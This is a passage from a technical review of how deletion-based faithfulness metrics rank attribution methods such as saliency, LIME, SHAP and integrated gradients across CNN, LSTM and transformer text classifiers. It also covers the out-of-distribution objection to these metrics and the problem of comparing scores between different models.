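| Guided backprop., mean | 53.4 | 47.7 | 44.5 | 57.6 | 44.9 | 43.7 | 67.7 | 67.0 | 46.0 |
| Occlusion | 55.2 | 54.3 | 54.7 | 52.2 | 61.2 | 48.7 | 69.0 | 59.9 | 45.0 |
| Shapley sampling | 56.1 | 51.8 | 51.1 | 53.0 | 64.7 | 54.0 | 65.8 | 59.7 | 44.1 |
| Input × gradient, mean | 57.0 | 47.1 | 49.5 | 55.5 | 64.5 | 48.7 | 64.5 | 62.1 | 43.6 |
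| Random scores | 56.1 | 56.1 | 56.1 | 56.5 | 56.5 | 56.5 | 49.3 | 49.3 | 49.3 |

### What carries over

The same four methods score highest for every network and dataset, and they lead by a wide margin on e-SNLI and tweets. They include all three gradient methods that use the norm. Any of the four that was chosen for the CNN would also have been a good choice for BERT and the LSTM.

The four leading variants overlap. Saliency and guided backpropagation get almost identical scores when both use the norm, so they are practically one method here. Saliency also scores the same with the mean as with the norm, probably because its usual definition takes absolute values, which can't cancel in an average. If so, all four variants measure only how strongly the output reacts to a token, not whether the token counts for or against the class.

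The way a method condenses each token's vector into a single number can affect its score more than the choice of network does. On e-SNLI, input × gradient scores 37.1 for BERT with the norm and 57.0 with the mean. With the norm, its scores for the three networks differ by at most 6.4 points. Two papers that both report "input × gradient on BERT" may therefore get very different scores if one uses the norm and the other the mean.

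### What does not

Below the top four, the order differs between architectures. On tweets, LIME comes fifth of nine for BERT, with 42.2, and last for the CNN, with 65.8. Random scores get 56.5, so LIME's ranking was clearly better than random for BERT and apparently worse than random for the CNN. Guided backpropagation with the mean comes last for BERT and fifth for the CNN. Among the five lower methods, the rank correlation between BERT and the CNN is −0.7 on both tweets and e-SNLI. Five methods are few for a correlation, and LIME's score for BERT on e-SNLI varied a lot between seeds (a standard deviation of 10.8), so the e-SNLI reversal is less certain. LIME's 24-point gap between BERT and the CNN on tweets is too large for seed variation to explain.

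The explanation methods rank similarly on the LSTM and the CNN. On tweets, the five lower-ranked methods are in exactly the same order for both networks, and on e-SNLI the rank correlation is 0.8. This is evidence that contextual encoding isn't the main reason BERT's order differs, because an LSTM's token vectors also depend on the whole text. BERT differs from both other networks in depth and pre-training, and either could be the cause.

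LIME's poor score for the CNN is still puzzling. LIME, occlusion and Shapley sampling all estimate what happens when words are removed, yet on tweets all three did worse than random at choosing which words to mask in the CNN. This seems inconsistent with Chan and colleagues' CNN results, where real attributions usually scored higher than random ones on comprehensiveness. Part of the problem may be that the attribution method replaces words with zeros while the test replaces them with a mask token, but nobody has checked.

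On film reviews, eight of nine explanation methods score no better than random for BERT, and seven of nine score no better than random for the CNN. The best methods for these two models beat random by about 0.2 points, while most methods' scores vary by 5 to 14 points between seeds. All nine methods beat random for the LSTM.

That last comparison is unreliable because the table has only one random baseline per dataset, shared by all three networks. Masking random words would lower each network's performance by a different amount, so a single number can't be the right baseline for all of them. The e-SNLI baseline and its standard deviation (56.05 ± 0.71) also match BERT's Shapley result to two decimals. This could be coincidence, but a copying error seems more likely, in which case one of the two results is missing.

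Atanasova and colleagues measured five properties of explanations: faithfulness, agreement with human markings, how well the scores predict the model's confidence, consistency between networks trained from different seeds, and consistency between similar texts. Gradient methods came first or second on the average of the five for every network and dataset. LIME had the best average for the CNN on tweets, despite having the worst score of all nine variants on the deletion test of faithfulness, because it did well on other properties such as consistency between seeds.

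### Is the CNN explained most faithfully?

Atanasova and colleagues write that the CNN has the highest faithfulness for seven of the nine methods, and suggest that its simple architecture is the reason. That count doesn't appear in their table, where the CNN has the lowest area of the three networks for six methods on e-SNLI, four on tweets and none on film reviews. Over all 27 combinations of method and dataset, the LSTM has the lowest area in 14, the CNN in ten and BERT in three.

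The areas of different networks are not comparable, so they do not show that the LSTM is explained best. The paper's formula subtracts performance on the masked texts from performance on the full texts, which would make a larger area better, but the table treats a smaller one as better. The LSTM's film-review results show that the table's numbers must be areas under the performance curve itself. Its F1 on full reviews is 0.57. If LIME's 44.4 were an average fall of 0.444, the F1 on masked reviews would average about 0.12, far below the 0.33 that a classifier gets by always choosing the same class.

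A weak classifier has a low F1 before any words are masked, so its curve starts low and the area under it is small. If an LSTM's F1 stayed at 0.567 however many words were masked, the model would have no important words for an explanation to find. Its area would still be 56.7, which is better than BERT's score for five of the nine methods on the same reviews.

The size of this effect on e-SNLI can be estimated. Once every word is masked, a classifier must give every input the same answer, which yields an F1 of about 0.17 on three equally common classes. BERT therefore falls to 0.17 from 0.89, and the CNN from 0.77. Suppose the CNN's curve had exactly the same shape as BERT's, compressed into this narrower range.

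| Method | BERT's area | BERT's area, squeezed | CNN's actual area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency, norm | 38.0 | 34.4 | 34.2 |
| Input × gradient, norm | 37.1 | 33.6 | 31.6 |

The lower starting point accounts for nearly all of the CNN's lead with saliency and for more than half of it with input × gradient. The two points that remain for input × gradient are smaller than the standard deviation between the CNN's own seeds, which is 2.8. There may be no difference left for the simple architecture to explain. (Later work divides by each model's own range to remove this effect, which brings problems of its own.)

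Differences in starting F1 don't affect rankings within one network, because every method starts from the same F1. They also can't explain LIME's result on tweets. The CNN's F1 there is lower than BERT's, which should make its area smaller, but LIME's area is 24 points larger on the CNN.

### Varying the context with the rest held fixed

Serrano and Smith made a cleaner comparison between encoders, the part of the network that turns words into token vectors. Their classifiers all end in an attention-weighted average followed by a linear layer, but use different encoders. A recurrent encoder lets each token's vector depend on the whole text, while a convolutional encoder limits it to the token and its two neighbours on either side. Some models have no encoder. In the versions that average over words, the recurrent and convolutional models differ in accuracy by only 0.9 to 2.4 percentage points,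 so differences in starting accuracy are much less of a concern.

Serrano and Smith switched off items in the final attention layer until the decision flipped, using four orders: random, by attention weight, by the gradient with respect to that weight, and by the product of the two. For the hierarchical recurrent models, whose last layer averages over sentences, Serrano and Smith give the share of decisions that flip after a single removal:

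| Dataset | Sentence with most attention removed | Random other sentence removed |
|---|---|---|
| Yahoo Answers | 9.2% | 1.8% |
| IMDB | 14.4% | 3.6% |
| Amazon | 10.3% | 5.4% |
| Yelp | 10.4% | 3.4% |

The encoder made a large difference when more words were removed. Recurrent models that average over words often kept their decision until most of the text was gone, even though these texts usually have hundreds of tokens and the task has at least five classes. Convolutional models changed theirs much sooner, and models without an encoder sooner still. For models without an encoder on Amazon reviews, the worst of the four deletion orders had to remove more than half of the words to change the decision in only 12.4% of texts, and the best order in 0.5%.

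Serrano and Smith suggest that a recurrent encoder spreads the evidence from a few informative words over many token vectors, so removing those words' vectors no longer removes the evidence. This fits the order of the three encoders. But random removal also flipped decisions faster in most models without an encoder, which they interpret as a sign that those decisions are more brittle. Part of the difference therefore comes from how easily each model's decisions flip, regardless of which explanation is tested.

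Whether a model had an encoder also affected which ranking was better. In all 16 models with an encoder, following the gradient ranking flipped the prediction sooner at least 1.6 times as often as following the attention ranking did. Without an encoder, attention weights did as well as gradients or better. Ranking by the product of the two was often best, with or without an encoder. As in Atanasova and colleagues' results, a single method can do well on all the networks, but how the others compare depends on the network.

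Even this comparison depends on the metric. In 14 of the 24 models, removing only the item ranked highest by gradient flipped fewer decisions than removing only the item with the most attention. The gradient ranking generally did better only when both rankings needed several removals to flip a decision.

### Word omission goes from best to worst

Chrysostomou and Aletras extended the comparison to BERT and deleted words from the input instead of switching off attention weights. They used five encoders: BERT, an LSTM, a GRU (a simpler relative of the LSTM), a CNN and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which processes each word separately, without context. Each encoder's outputs are combined in an attention-weighted average. The CNN has no max-pooling, so its results may not hold for a network like Kim's.

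The table shows decision flips for each encoder, averaged over five datasets and two forms of attention. The first column gives the percentage of predictions that flip when one word is deleted (higher is better). The other columns give the percentage of words that must be deleted before the prediction flips (lower is better).

| Encoder | One word: attention × gradient | Attention × gradient | Word omission | Input × gradient | Integrated gradients |
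|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 5.7 | 52 | 44 | 73 | 55 |
| LSTM | 8.3 | 44 | 42 | 41 | 33 |
| GRU | 8.3 | 43 | 41 | 36 | 31 |
| CNN | 13.9 | 27 | 43 | 31 | 26 |
| MLP | 13.7 | 17 | 36 | 22 | 22 |

Attention × gradient generally scores worse on encoders that use more context. On both metrics, it does worst on BERT, better on the recurrent networks, and best on the CNN and MLP. Chrysostomou and Aletras propose that when an encoder mixes in less context, attention matters more to the model and so explains it better.

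With word omission, by contrast, 43.5% of the words must be deleted to flip BERT's prediction and 43.4% to flip the CNN's. With integrated gradients, the figures are 55% and 26%. Whether BERT looks much harder to explain than a CNN thus depends on the method used to compare them. A gap remains when the best of these last three methods is used for each network, with 44% for BERT and 26% for the CNN.

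Word omission's ranking reverses consistently between BERT and the CNN. For BERT, it was the best of the three non-attention methods in nine of ten cases (five datasets with two forms of attention). For the CNN and the MLP, it was the worst in all ten. The recurrent networks are again closer to the CNN. Word omission was worst in 12 of their 20 cases, and integrated gradients was best or tied for best in 17.

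Word omission may do well only on BERT because gradients describe shallow networks better than deep ones. In a network with one layer of filters, the gradient at the full text may still predict fairly well what happens when a word is removed. It may not do so in BERT, which has twelve layers, and actually removing the word would then give better information. Word omission also removes words exactly as this test does, but that can't explain the difference because it should help on every encoder. The depth explanation is a guess from the pattern of results, and training BERT-like models of different depths would test it.

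Accuracy can't easily explain the reversal either. On one dataset of hospital discharge summaries, labelled as acute or chronic anaemia, BERT is less accurate than the CNN (F1 of 0.82 to 0.84, against 0.88 to 0.89) because the summaries are too long for it. With integrated gradients, flipping BERT's prediction still required deleting 43% and 26% of the words under the two forms of attention, while flipping the CNN's required deleting only 2% under either. With word omission, the figures were 24% and 21% for BERT, and 26% and 43% for the CNN.

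These results seem to contradict Atanasova and colleagues, who found that input × gradient with the norm was among the best methods for BERT and that occlusion was close to random on short texts. In Chrysostomou and Aletras's table, input × gradient is the worst of the three methods for BERT in all ten cases. If Chrysostomou and Aletras summed the signed products for each word, their method resembles the mean variant, which also did poorly for BERT in the earlier study. The occlusion results are harder to reconcile. Atanasova and colleagues masked words and measured F1, while Chrysostomou and Aletras deleted words until the prediction changed, and the two studies used different datasets.

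Chrysostomou and Aletras also changed the networks. Their task-scaling method multiplies each word's part of the attention average by a learned number that depends on the word and not on its context. They retrained every classifier this way, and F1 stayed about the same. With attention × gradient, the share of words needed for a flip changed as follows:

| Encoder | Original | With task-scaling |
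|---|---|---|
| BERT | 52% | 29% |
| LSTM | 44% | 20% |
| GRU | 43% | 16% |
| CNN | 27% | 16% |
| MLP | 17% | 15% |

The recurrent networks caught up with the CNN, even though their encoders still mix context across the whole text. A difference between recurrent networks and CNNs on a deletion metric may therefore come from the layers above the encoder. The retrained classifiers are also different models, and they may change their predictions after fewer deletions because their decisions now depend on fewer words.

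### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Several recent studies rank methods on more than one transformer and find stable results. *Cross-Domain Faithfulness Evaluation of SHAP and Attention-Based Explanations in Transformer NLP Models* (Firmawan and Darnoto, July 2026) compared SHAP with attention weights on BERT, RoBERTa, DistilBERT and DeBERTa. SHAP did better on all four models in tests that removed the top-scored tokens, both on IMDB reviews and on tweets labelled for hate speech. The hate-speech result is weaker evidence because the best of the four models was right 91.3% of the time, while a classifier that always answered "not hate speech" would be right 94.2% of the time.

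*Contrast-CAT* (2025) introduced an attribution method that contrasts a text's activations with those of other texts. The method beat its competitors on BERT, DistilBERT, RoBERTa and Llama 2. On DistilBERT, its AOPC was on average 1.31 times that of the second-best method. This agreement is useful to people who only work with transformers, but it can't show whether a ranking would hold on a CNN. The older studies suggest that rankings change between transformers and CNNs.

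*DeepFaith* (2025) tests both an LSTM and a transformer on IMDB and AG News. The method it proposes had the best overall faithfulness for both networks on IMDB, but only matched the best existing method on AG News. At least for first place, the dataset mattered more than the architecture.

Some methods need a redesign to work on a different architecture. SIDU, for example, began as a method for image CNNs, and researchers later adapted it to text CNNs. It builds masks from a CNN's feature maps (the outputs of its filters at each position), then favours masks that preserve the original prediction and produce predictions different from those of other masks. In *Explaining Transformers Through Similarity Difference and Uniqueness Masks*, Parola, Sabet Jahromi and colleagues adapted SIDU to BERT and RoBERTa, which have no such maps. They instead built masks from the similarity between each token's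 final vector and the classification token's. One version clusters tokens by the angles between vectors, and the other adds tokens in order of similarity.

To compare the results, they averaged the scores inside and outside the passages that people had marked as relevant. For BERT on film reviews:

| Method | Average score inside marked passages | Outside |
|---|---|---|
| SIDU with clusters | 0.821 | 0.814 |
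| SIDU in order of similarity | 0.735 | 0.341 |
| SHAP | 0.583 | 0.030 |
| LIME | 0.312 | 0.011 |

The cluster version hardly distinguishes the marked passages from the rest. The other version does, though it also gives fairly high scores to much of the remaining text. Both versions adapt SIDU to transformers, yet they perform differently, so a method's record on CNNs is a poor guide to how an adaptation will perform. This test measures plausibility, and Parola and colleagues ran no deletion test, so it is unknown whether either version is faithful.

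The most systematic comparison of CNNs and transformers uses images. In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) tested 13 attribution methods on eight networks with the same data, preprocessing and metric settings. They conclude that rankings from CNNs do not reliably transfer to transformers. Grad-CAM++, which weights a network's last feature maps by their gradients, failed on transformers with global attention, and attention rollout can't be computed for a CNN.

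Their evidence about faithfulness is weaker than their headline claim suggests. The changes they stress concern localisation (whether the scores fall on the object in the picture) and robustness to small changes in the image. Faithfulness correlation, the measure closest to the metrics for text, barely differed between methods. Seven of the eight networks are transformer variants, so the comparison includes only one CNN. Text classification still lacks a benchmark that applies the same methods, datasets and metric settings to a max-pooled CNN and a range of transformers, with a separate random baseline for each model.

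## How much of a score is the model's reaction to damaged text?

Deleting words can remove evidence the model uses, but it also damages the text. A sentence with half its words missing is out-of-distribution, meaning the model was not trained on anything like it. Part of any fall in the output may therefore be a reaction to the damage, but a deletion metric counts the whole fall as lost evidence.

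Networks tend to be less confident on unfamiliar inputs, so unimportant tokens can look important when they are replaced. Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*, believed they were the first to raise this objection for text. In their example, a classifier gives "It's also, clearly, great fun" a 0.979 probability of being positive. Replacing the second comma with a padding token, which normally fills unused space after short texts, lowers the probability to 0.890, even though the comma expresses no sentiment. In 500 film-review sentences, words that people had tagged as neutral scored 0.175 on average when the experimenters blanked them out, and 0.053 when they averaged over likely replacement words instead.

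### A prediction that recovers as words disappear

*Robust Infidelity* (Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz, 2023) is the fullest study of the problem. It begins with a phrase from a positive film review, "The beautiful images and solemn words". Integrated gradients ranks "beautiful", "images" and "solemn" as the most important words. The table gives the probability of "positive", in per cent, as words are removed in order of importance. In the middle column, an unknown token replaces each removed word, and in the last column, the words are deleted without a replacement.

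| Latest word removed | Masked | Deleted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.1 | 99.1 |
| beautiful | 97.6 | 98.6 |
| images | 96.4 | 96.4 |
| solemn | 71.7 | 88.0 |
| The | 86.0 | 94.2 |
| and | 94.8 | 94.6 |

The attribution did well, since the probability is lowest when its top three words are masked. But masking "The" and "and" as well brings the probability back to 94.8%, even though the text then contains no praise, only five unknown tokens and the word "words".

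A decision-flip metric gives this attribution the worst possible score because the prediction never changes. The score from a probability-based metric depends on how many words are masked. The probability is down 27.4 points after three words are masked, but only 4.3 after five.

### Equal accuracy, unequal scores

Crothers and colleagues then compared BERT with RoBERTa on four datasets: film reviews, tweets about climate change, and two collections of online comments that people had labelled as toxic or not. They masked tokens in the order given by integrated gradients. Their score, fidelity, is 100% minus the average fraction-of-tokens score, so higher is better. A text whose prediction never changes counts as zero.

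| | Film reviews | Wikipedia comments | Civil Comments | Climate tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1: BERT | 91.0 | 90.3 | 83.6 | 65.0 |
| F1: RoBERTa | 92.0 | 90.7 | 83.0 | 74.6 |
| Fidelity: BERT | 49.1 | 30.4 | 10.3 | 67.8 |
| Fidelity: RoBERTa | 45.5 | 11.8 | 5.0 | 72.2 |
| Never changes: BERT | 35.0% | 9.0% | 88.0% | 5.5% |
| Never changes: RoBERTa | 35.5% | 86.0% | 94.0% | 14.0% |

On Wikipedia comments, the two models are almost equally accurate, but BERT's fidelity is more than twice RoBERTa's because RoBERTa never changes its prediction on 86% of the comments. Those comments score zero, so the other 14% must have an average fidelity of about 84 to produce the overall 11.8, which means that their predictions flip after roughly a sixth of their tokens are deleted. The same calculation for BERT gives an average of 33 on the comments that flip. RoBERTa therefore scores far better than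 BERT if one leaves out the texts that never flip, as Serrano and Smith do.

About 91% of the Wikipedia comments are not toxic, and masking words in an inoffensive comment will rarely make it toxic. RoBERTa's stable predictions are arguably a strength, as Crothers and colleagues point out. BERT's prediction changed on 91% of the comments, so it must have classified most of the inoffensive ones as toxic after masking. These changes are hard to explain as a loss of evidence, but they gave BERT a higher score than RoBERTa.

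Crothers and colleagues also checked whether masked texts have unusual representations inside the models. They averaged each text's token vectors from the second-to-last layer and compared the averages for masked and complete texts. Masking changed the direction of the average vector in both BERT and RoBERTa on all four datasets. For climate tweets, masking as many tokens as half the average tweet length moved the vector by a cosine distance of 0.46 in BERT and 0.34 in RoBERTa. For film reviews, which averaged 12 tokens, masking two tokens put the texts far outside the original cluster on a two-dimensional map.

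RoBERTa's vectors for Wikipedia comments moved less than BERT's when tokens were deleted, which may be why its predictions so rarely changed. The size of the shift isn't enough to tell whether a model is reacting to damaged text or to lost evidence, because a text's vector should move when its important words are deleted. BERT's "toxic" predictions for inoffensive comments are better evidence of a reaction to damage.

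### Deletion as an adversarial attack

An adversarial attack makes a small change to a text that flips the model's prediction but shouldn't change the correct answer. Crothers and colleagues note that masking often fits this description. In one of their examples, BERT correctly classifies a news item beginning "venezuela prepares for chavez recall vote" as world news. It switches to business news when an attack program replaces "vote" with "election", and also when "vote" is masked. A deletion test counts this flip as a sign that the explanation is faithful, even though the same flip is considered a weakness in the model when an attack causes it.

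Some earlier experiments had suggested that training a model on attacked texts raises its faithfulness scores. Crothers and colleagues tested this with 32 retrained models, one for each combination of classifier and attack program, and found no consistent effect across datasets.

On unattacked texts from the two toxicity datasets, all 16 retrained models scored higher than before. RoBERTa's fidelity on Civil Comments rose from 5.0 to between 60.3 and 86.9, depending on the attack. On unattacked film reviews and climate tweets, no score moved by more than four points. Retraining may have changed the class that the toxicity models give to heavily masked comments, but nobody has checked. Results on attacked texts were more erratic. BERT's fidelity on Civil Comments was 8.9 after training against one attack program and 80.7 after training against another.

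Crothers and colleagues propose calling the measured property "sensitivity to iterative masking". They accept such scores for comparing explanations of one model, but advise against using them to decide which of two models is more interpretable. They also recommend asking whether removing words would change the correct answer for the task, and whether a model should depend on very few words.

### Confidence without content

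In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) removed words in the opposite order, repeatedly deleting the least important word for as long as the prediction stayed the same. One system had to answer "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" from a paragraph of text. When the question was reduced to "did", the system gave the same correct answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

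Questions about a paragraph shrank to an average of 2.3 words, and sentences in an inference task shrank to 1.5. People did much worse on both tasks with the shortened text. Their score on the paragraph questions fell from 80.6 to 31.7, and they found the remaining words about as sensible as a random selection.

This bears most directly on sufficiency. The word "did" would score 0.78 − 0.91 = −0.13, an excellent score for an explanation that explains nothing. The systems predate BERT, however, and the problem may be milder in sentiment classification. *Adapt or Get Left Behind* applied the same procedure to BERT sentiment models, and most of the shortened texts that *Adapt or Get Left Behind* (2019) discusses still made sense. (The procedure never removed the words that named the thing under review, so it could not reduce a text quite as far.)

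Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021), in *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, asked what happens when the classifier has learned nothing about its task. They kept a trained model's encoder but gave the layers above it random weights. The table shows the average percentage of tokens they had to mask to flip BERT's prediction on film-review sentences (lower is better).

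| Attribution method | Trained | Random top layers |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 22 | 26 |
| Integrated gradients | 38 | 43 |
| Gradient saliency | 50 | 42 |
| Random scores | 61 | 49 |

SHAP did almost as well on the untrained classifier as on the trained one, and it easily beat random scores on both. The same was true of most other combinations of model and dataset.

Zafar and colleagues count this as a failed test, but a method can be faithful to a model that has learned nothing. SHAP masks tokens and records the output, so it can also find the tokens that sway a random classifier. A good deletion score therefore shows that an attribution predicts how the model responds to masking, but not whether those responses come from anything the model learned about the task.

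In their other test, Zafar and colleagues compared two trained models that differed only in the random starting weights of the top layers. The models made the same prediction 88% to 98% of the time, but the overlap between each model's top quarter of tokens (tokens in both sets as a share of tokens in either) averaged only 56% for integrated gradients and 65% for SHAP. Crothers and colleagues cite this as evidence that deletion scores depend on initialisation, but Zafar and colleagues compared the models' attributions, not their deletion scores.

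Recent work confirms that attributions can vary with the random seed used in training. In *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026) trained 200 copies of RoBERTa or its French counterpart on each dataset, each with a different seed. Among equally accurate copies, explanations were nearly identical when a single first name determined the class. For a class marked only by the absence of that name, the correlation with the average explanation fell to about 0.7. They did not run deletion tests.

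### The objection on current language models

No study seems to have repeated the BERT and RoBERTa comparison on newer classifiers, but related problems appear in large language models. In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) kept the 20% of tokens with the highest attention or gradient scores, deleted the rest, and compared the result with random selections of the same size. They tested seven models with up to eight billion parameters on four English datasets. The explanation did worse than random selection in 18 of the 56 combinations of model, dataset and scoring method.

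Basu and Chakraborty also tested ten larger models on reasoning tasks, removing steps of written reasoning instead of single tokens. Llama-70B had a high comprehensiveness score of 0.86 on film reviews, but the chosen steps beat random ones only 20% of the time. They conclude that high raw scores often reflect degraded input, because removing almost anything harms the output.

Large models can also react too little to damaged text, so the error can go in either direction. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, warn that a model may keep predicting a sentiment after every sentiment word has been removed, or may refuse to answer a strange-looking text. When generating text, a model can fill the gap from memory, which limits comprehensiveness for every attribution method, according to *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs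 via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026).

### Should an explanation cover strange inputs too?

A defender of deletion tests can reply that a faithful explanation should describe the model as it is, including its reactions to strange texts. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) largely agree in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. They write that there is "no ambiguity" about why a single trained model's confidence fell: the experimenter replaced some words. Training on such texts might have changed the response, but it would also have produced a different model.

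Feng and colleagues make a similar argument about a question asking where the Broncos practised for the Super Bowl. The paragraph says where both teams practised, so the question can't be answered without "Broncos", yet removing the name hardly changes the system's confidence. An attribution that gives "Broncos" a low score therefore describes the system correctly, and the flaw is in the system. Herrewijnen and colleagues add that if deleting the words that supposedly explain a prediction leaves it unchanged, this can count against the explanation.

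Hase and colleagues still object to out-of-distribution tests, because people take an explanation to show what the model learned to treat as evidence. Suppose someone trains BERT to classify single words as positive or negative, then explains each prediction by masking the word. Every score depends on BERT's output for a lone mask token, an input that never occurred in that training. The random seed and the designer's settings largely determine that output, so they also influence every explanation.

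To find out how much a model's reaction to damaged text affects the score, Hase and colleagues trained BERT on both original texts and damaged copies. They then tried up to 1,000 random sets of words for each text and recorded the best comprehensiveness they found, in percentage points.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | With damaged copies | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 87.4 | 84.6 | 3% |
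| BoolQ | 55.8 | 31.6 | 43% |
| Evidence Inference | 42.8 | 26.5 | 38% |
| FEVER | 32.5 | 18.8 | 42% |
| MultiRC | 35.3 | 22.2 | 37% |

SNLI consists of pairs of short sentences, while the other four datasets pair a question or claim with a longer document. On those four, the score fell by about 40% when the model had been trained on damaged text.

That figure probably overstates the effect of damage. The new training rewarded models for giving the right answer from as little as 5% of the text, so they may have learned to use redundant evidence that the ordinary models did not use. Deleting a few words would then change their predictions less, for reasons unrelated to how strange the text looks.

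The defender's reply works if an explanation is meant only to predict what happens when words are removed. Replacing the comma in "clearly, great fun" did lower the probability by 0.089. But the reply doesn't justify treating the size of that drop as the amount of evidence in the comma, as most people would.

### Text CNNs

Nearly all of these experiments used transformers or recurrent networks, and CNNs react differently to damaged text. A CNN has no mask token from pre-training, and its vector for the unknown token is often randomly initialized and gets little training. Deleting words rather than replacing them affects a one-layer CNN's reaction to damage only through the new windows that form around the gaps.

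With heavy deletion, however, most windows in the shortened text did not appear in the original. If the experimenter deletes words at random, a three-word window is an original one only if the two words that followed its first word were both kept. For a five-word window, the next four words must all have been kept.

| Words deleted | Original three-word windows | Original five-word windows |
|---|---|---|
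| 10% | 81% | 66% |
| 20% | 64% | 41% |
| 50% | 25% | 6% |

Some of the new windows that deletion creates may score higher than every original window, as Jacovi and colleagues' work on unnatural word sequences suggests. A CNN should therefore be fairly safe from damage when comprehensiveness deletes 10% of the tokens, but much less so when it deletes 50% or when sufficiency deletes most of the text.

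The earliest deletion tests on text CNNs avoided creating new word windows by setting word vectors to zero, so that a filter lost only the zeroed word's term. In the earlier example, zeroing "not" would raise the score of "is not good" from 1.7 to 5.1. *Explaining Predictions of Non-Linear Classifiers in NLP* (2016) used this method on a CNN, with random deletion as a baseline. One experiment zeroed the most relevant words in correctly classified documents, and the other zeroed the words least relevant to the true class in misclassified documents. Ranking words by layer-wise relevance propagation worked best in both. Every ranking removed the same number of words, so damage alone can't explain that result.

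*Evaluating Text Classification Robustness to Part-of-Speech Adversarial Examples* (2024), a later attack study, supports the same conclusion. It reports that deleting selected verbs, adjectives and nouns lowered a CNN's accuracy from 97% to between 54% and 73%. The choice of words mattered more than the number deleted, and sometimes deleting one word was enough to change the classification. If the CNN were mainly reacting to damage, deleting more words should have lowered accuracy more. But some of the deleted words carried the sentiment, so the study can't show how much of the loss was a reaction to damage.

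Chan and colleagues' diagnosticity results also suggest that damage doesn't hide the evidence in a CNN, because real attributions beat random ones on comprehensiveness in about three quarters of pairs. None of these results measures the size of the effect. Kim and colleagues trained a CNN alongside BERT and an LSTM, but their main results don't separately report how blanking tokens affected the CNN. Studies of text CNNs also have no equivalent of the untrained-classifier test or of training on damaged copies.

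A one-layer CNN would make the reaction to damaged text unusually easy to measure, because one can trace each pooled value to the window that produced it. An experimenter could delete the top-ranked words and count how many of the new pooled values come from windows that were not in the original text.

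## Can a score from one model be compared with a score from another?

A model's deletion scores depend on how many words it relies on and how it combines them, as well as on how it reacts to damaged text, so equally good explanations of two models can score differently. Edin and colleagues demonstrate this with four tiny models whose workings are fully known. They also found eleven published studies that compare AOPC scores between models, and warn that those studies' conclusions may be wrong.

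### Four small models

Each model has four inputs, each of which is 1 if its word is present and 0 if it is missing. All four models output 1 for the full text.

- Spread: $0.2x_1 + 0.3x_2 + 0.1x_3 + 0.4x_4$
- Concentrated: $0.1x_2 + 0.7x_3 + 0.2x_4$
- OR: $0.7(x_1 \lor x_2) + 0.3(x_3 \lor x_4)$
- AND: $0.7(x_1 \land x_2) + 0.3(x_3 \land x_4)$

The spread and concentrated models are additive, so each word's true contribution is its weight, and an attribution that lists the weights is perfectly faithful. In the table, the rows in which the highest-scored words are removed first show comprehensiveness, and the other rows show sufficiency.

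| Model | Removed first | Fall after 1, 2, 3 and 4 words | AOPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread | Highest | 0.4, 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 | 3.0 / 4 = 0.75 |
| Concentrated | Highest | 0.7, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 | 3.6 / 4 = 0.90 |
| Spread | Lowest | 0.1, 0.3, 0.6, 1.0 | 2.0 / 4 = 0.50 |
| Concentrated | Lowest | 0.0, 0.1, 0.3, 1.0 | 1.4 / 4 = 0.35 |

Neither attribution contains any error. The concentrated model scores better on both metrics only because it relies mostly on one word. Edin and colleagues accept that relying on few words may be good in a model, but they think researchers should measure it separately from faithfulness.

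A pair of words counts in full in the OR model if at least one is present, but in the AND model only if both are. Neither model has weights that directly give the true contributions, so Edin and colleagues tried all 24 orders of removal and recorded the highest and lowest AOPC.

| Model | Order of removal | Falls | AOPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR, highest | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0.0, 0.7, 0.7, 1.0 | 2.4 / 4 = 0.60 |
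| OR, lowest | 1, 3, 4, 2 | 0.0, 0.0, 0.3, 1.0 | 1.3 / 4 = 0.325 |
| AND, highest | 1, 3, 2, 4 | 0.7, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 | 3.7 / 4 = 0.925 |
| AND, lowest | 3, 4, 1, 2 | 0.3, 0.3, 1.0, 1.0 | 2.6 / 4 = 0.65 |

On comprehensiveness, the worst possible order for the AND model scores 0.65 and the best possible order for the OR model scores 0.60, so every explanation of the AND model scores better than every explanation of the OR model. The reverse is true on sufficiency, where lower is better.

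The limits also reflect how a model combines words. In an additive model with four words and an output of 1, the highest and lowest AOPC always add up to 1.25, as they do for the spread model (0.75 + 0.50) and the concentrated one (0.90 + 0.35). The OR model's limits add up to only 0.925, because redundant words delay the fall in output. The AND model's limits add up to 1.575, because deleting one word of a pair also removes the other's contribution.

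### Are CNNs OR-like and transformers AND-like?

Edin and colleagues expect real networks to show the same effects because attention and activation functions make words interact. They don't say which architecture resembles which toy model, so what follows is an inference from the mechanisms.

A one-layer CNN with max-pooling can be either the OR model or the AND model. Suppose one filter responds equally to words 1 and 2, which are far apart, and another responds equally to words 3 and 4, which are also far apart. If the linear layer weights the two filters by 0.7 and 0.3, the network is the OR model. If the words in each pair are instead neighbours, and each filter outputs zero unless both of its words are in the window, the network is the AND model. In such a CNN, a word can make a distant word redundant, but it can't be required for the distant word to have an effect before the softmax.

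In a transformer, words can depend on each other at any distance, as "never" and "fails" did in the earlier double negative. But attention also produces redundancy. In the earlier four-word attention average, removing the strong words first gives an AOPC of 0.79 of the full output, and removing the neutral words first gives 0.10 (if the output counts as zero once no words are left). These add up to 0.89, well below 1.25, so this average is on the OR side. The softmax can add redundancy in either architecture, because a very confident classifier's probability barely moves until several words are removed.

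By this reasoning, a CNN should have a low upper limit on long reviews that repeat their praise, while BERT's limit could be low or high. Nobody seems to have measured this for text.

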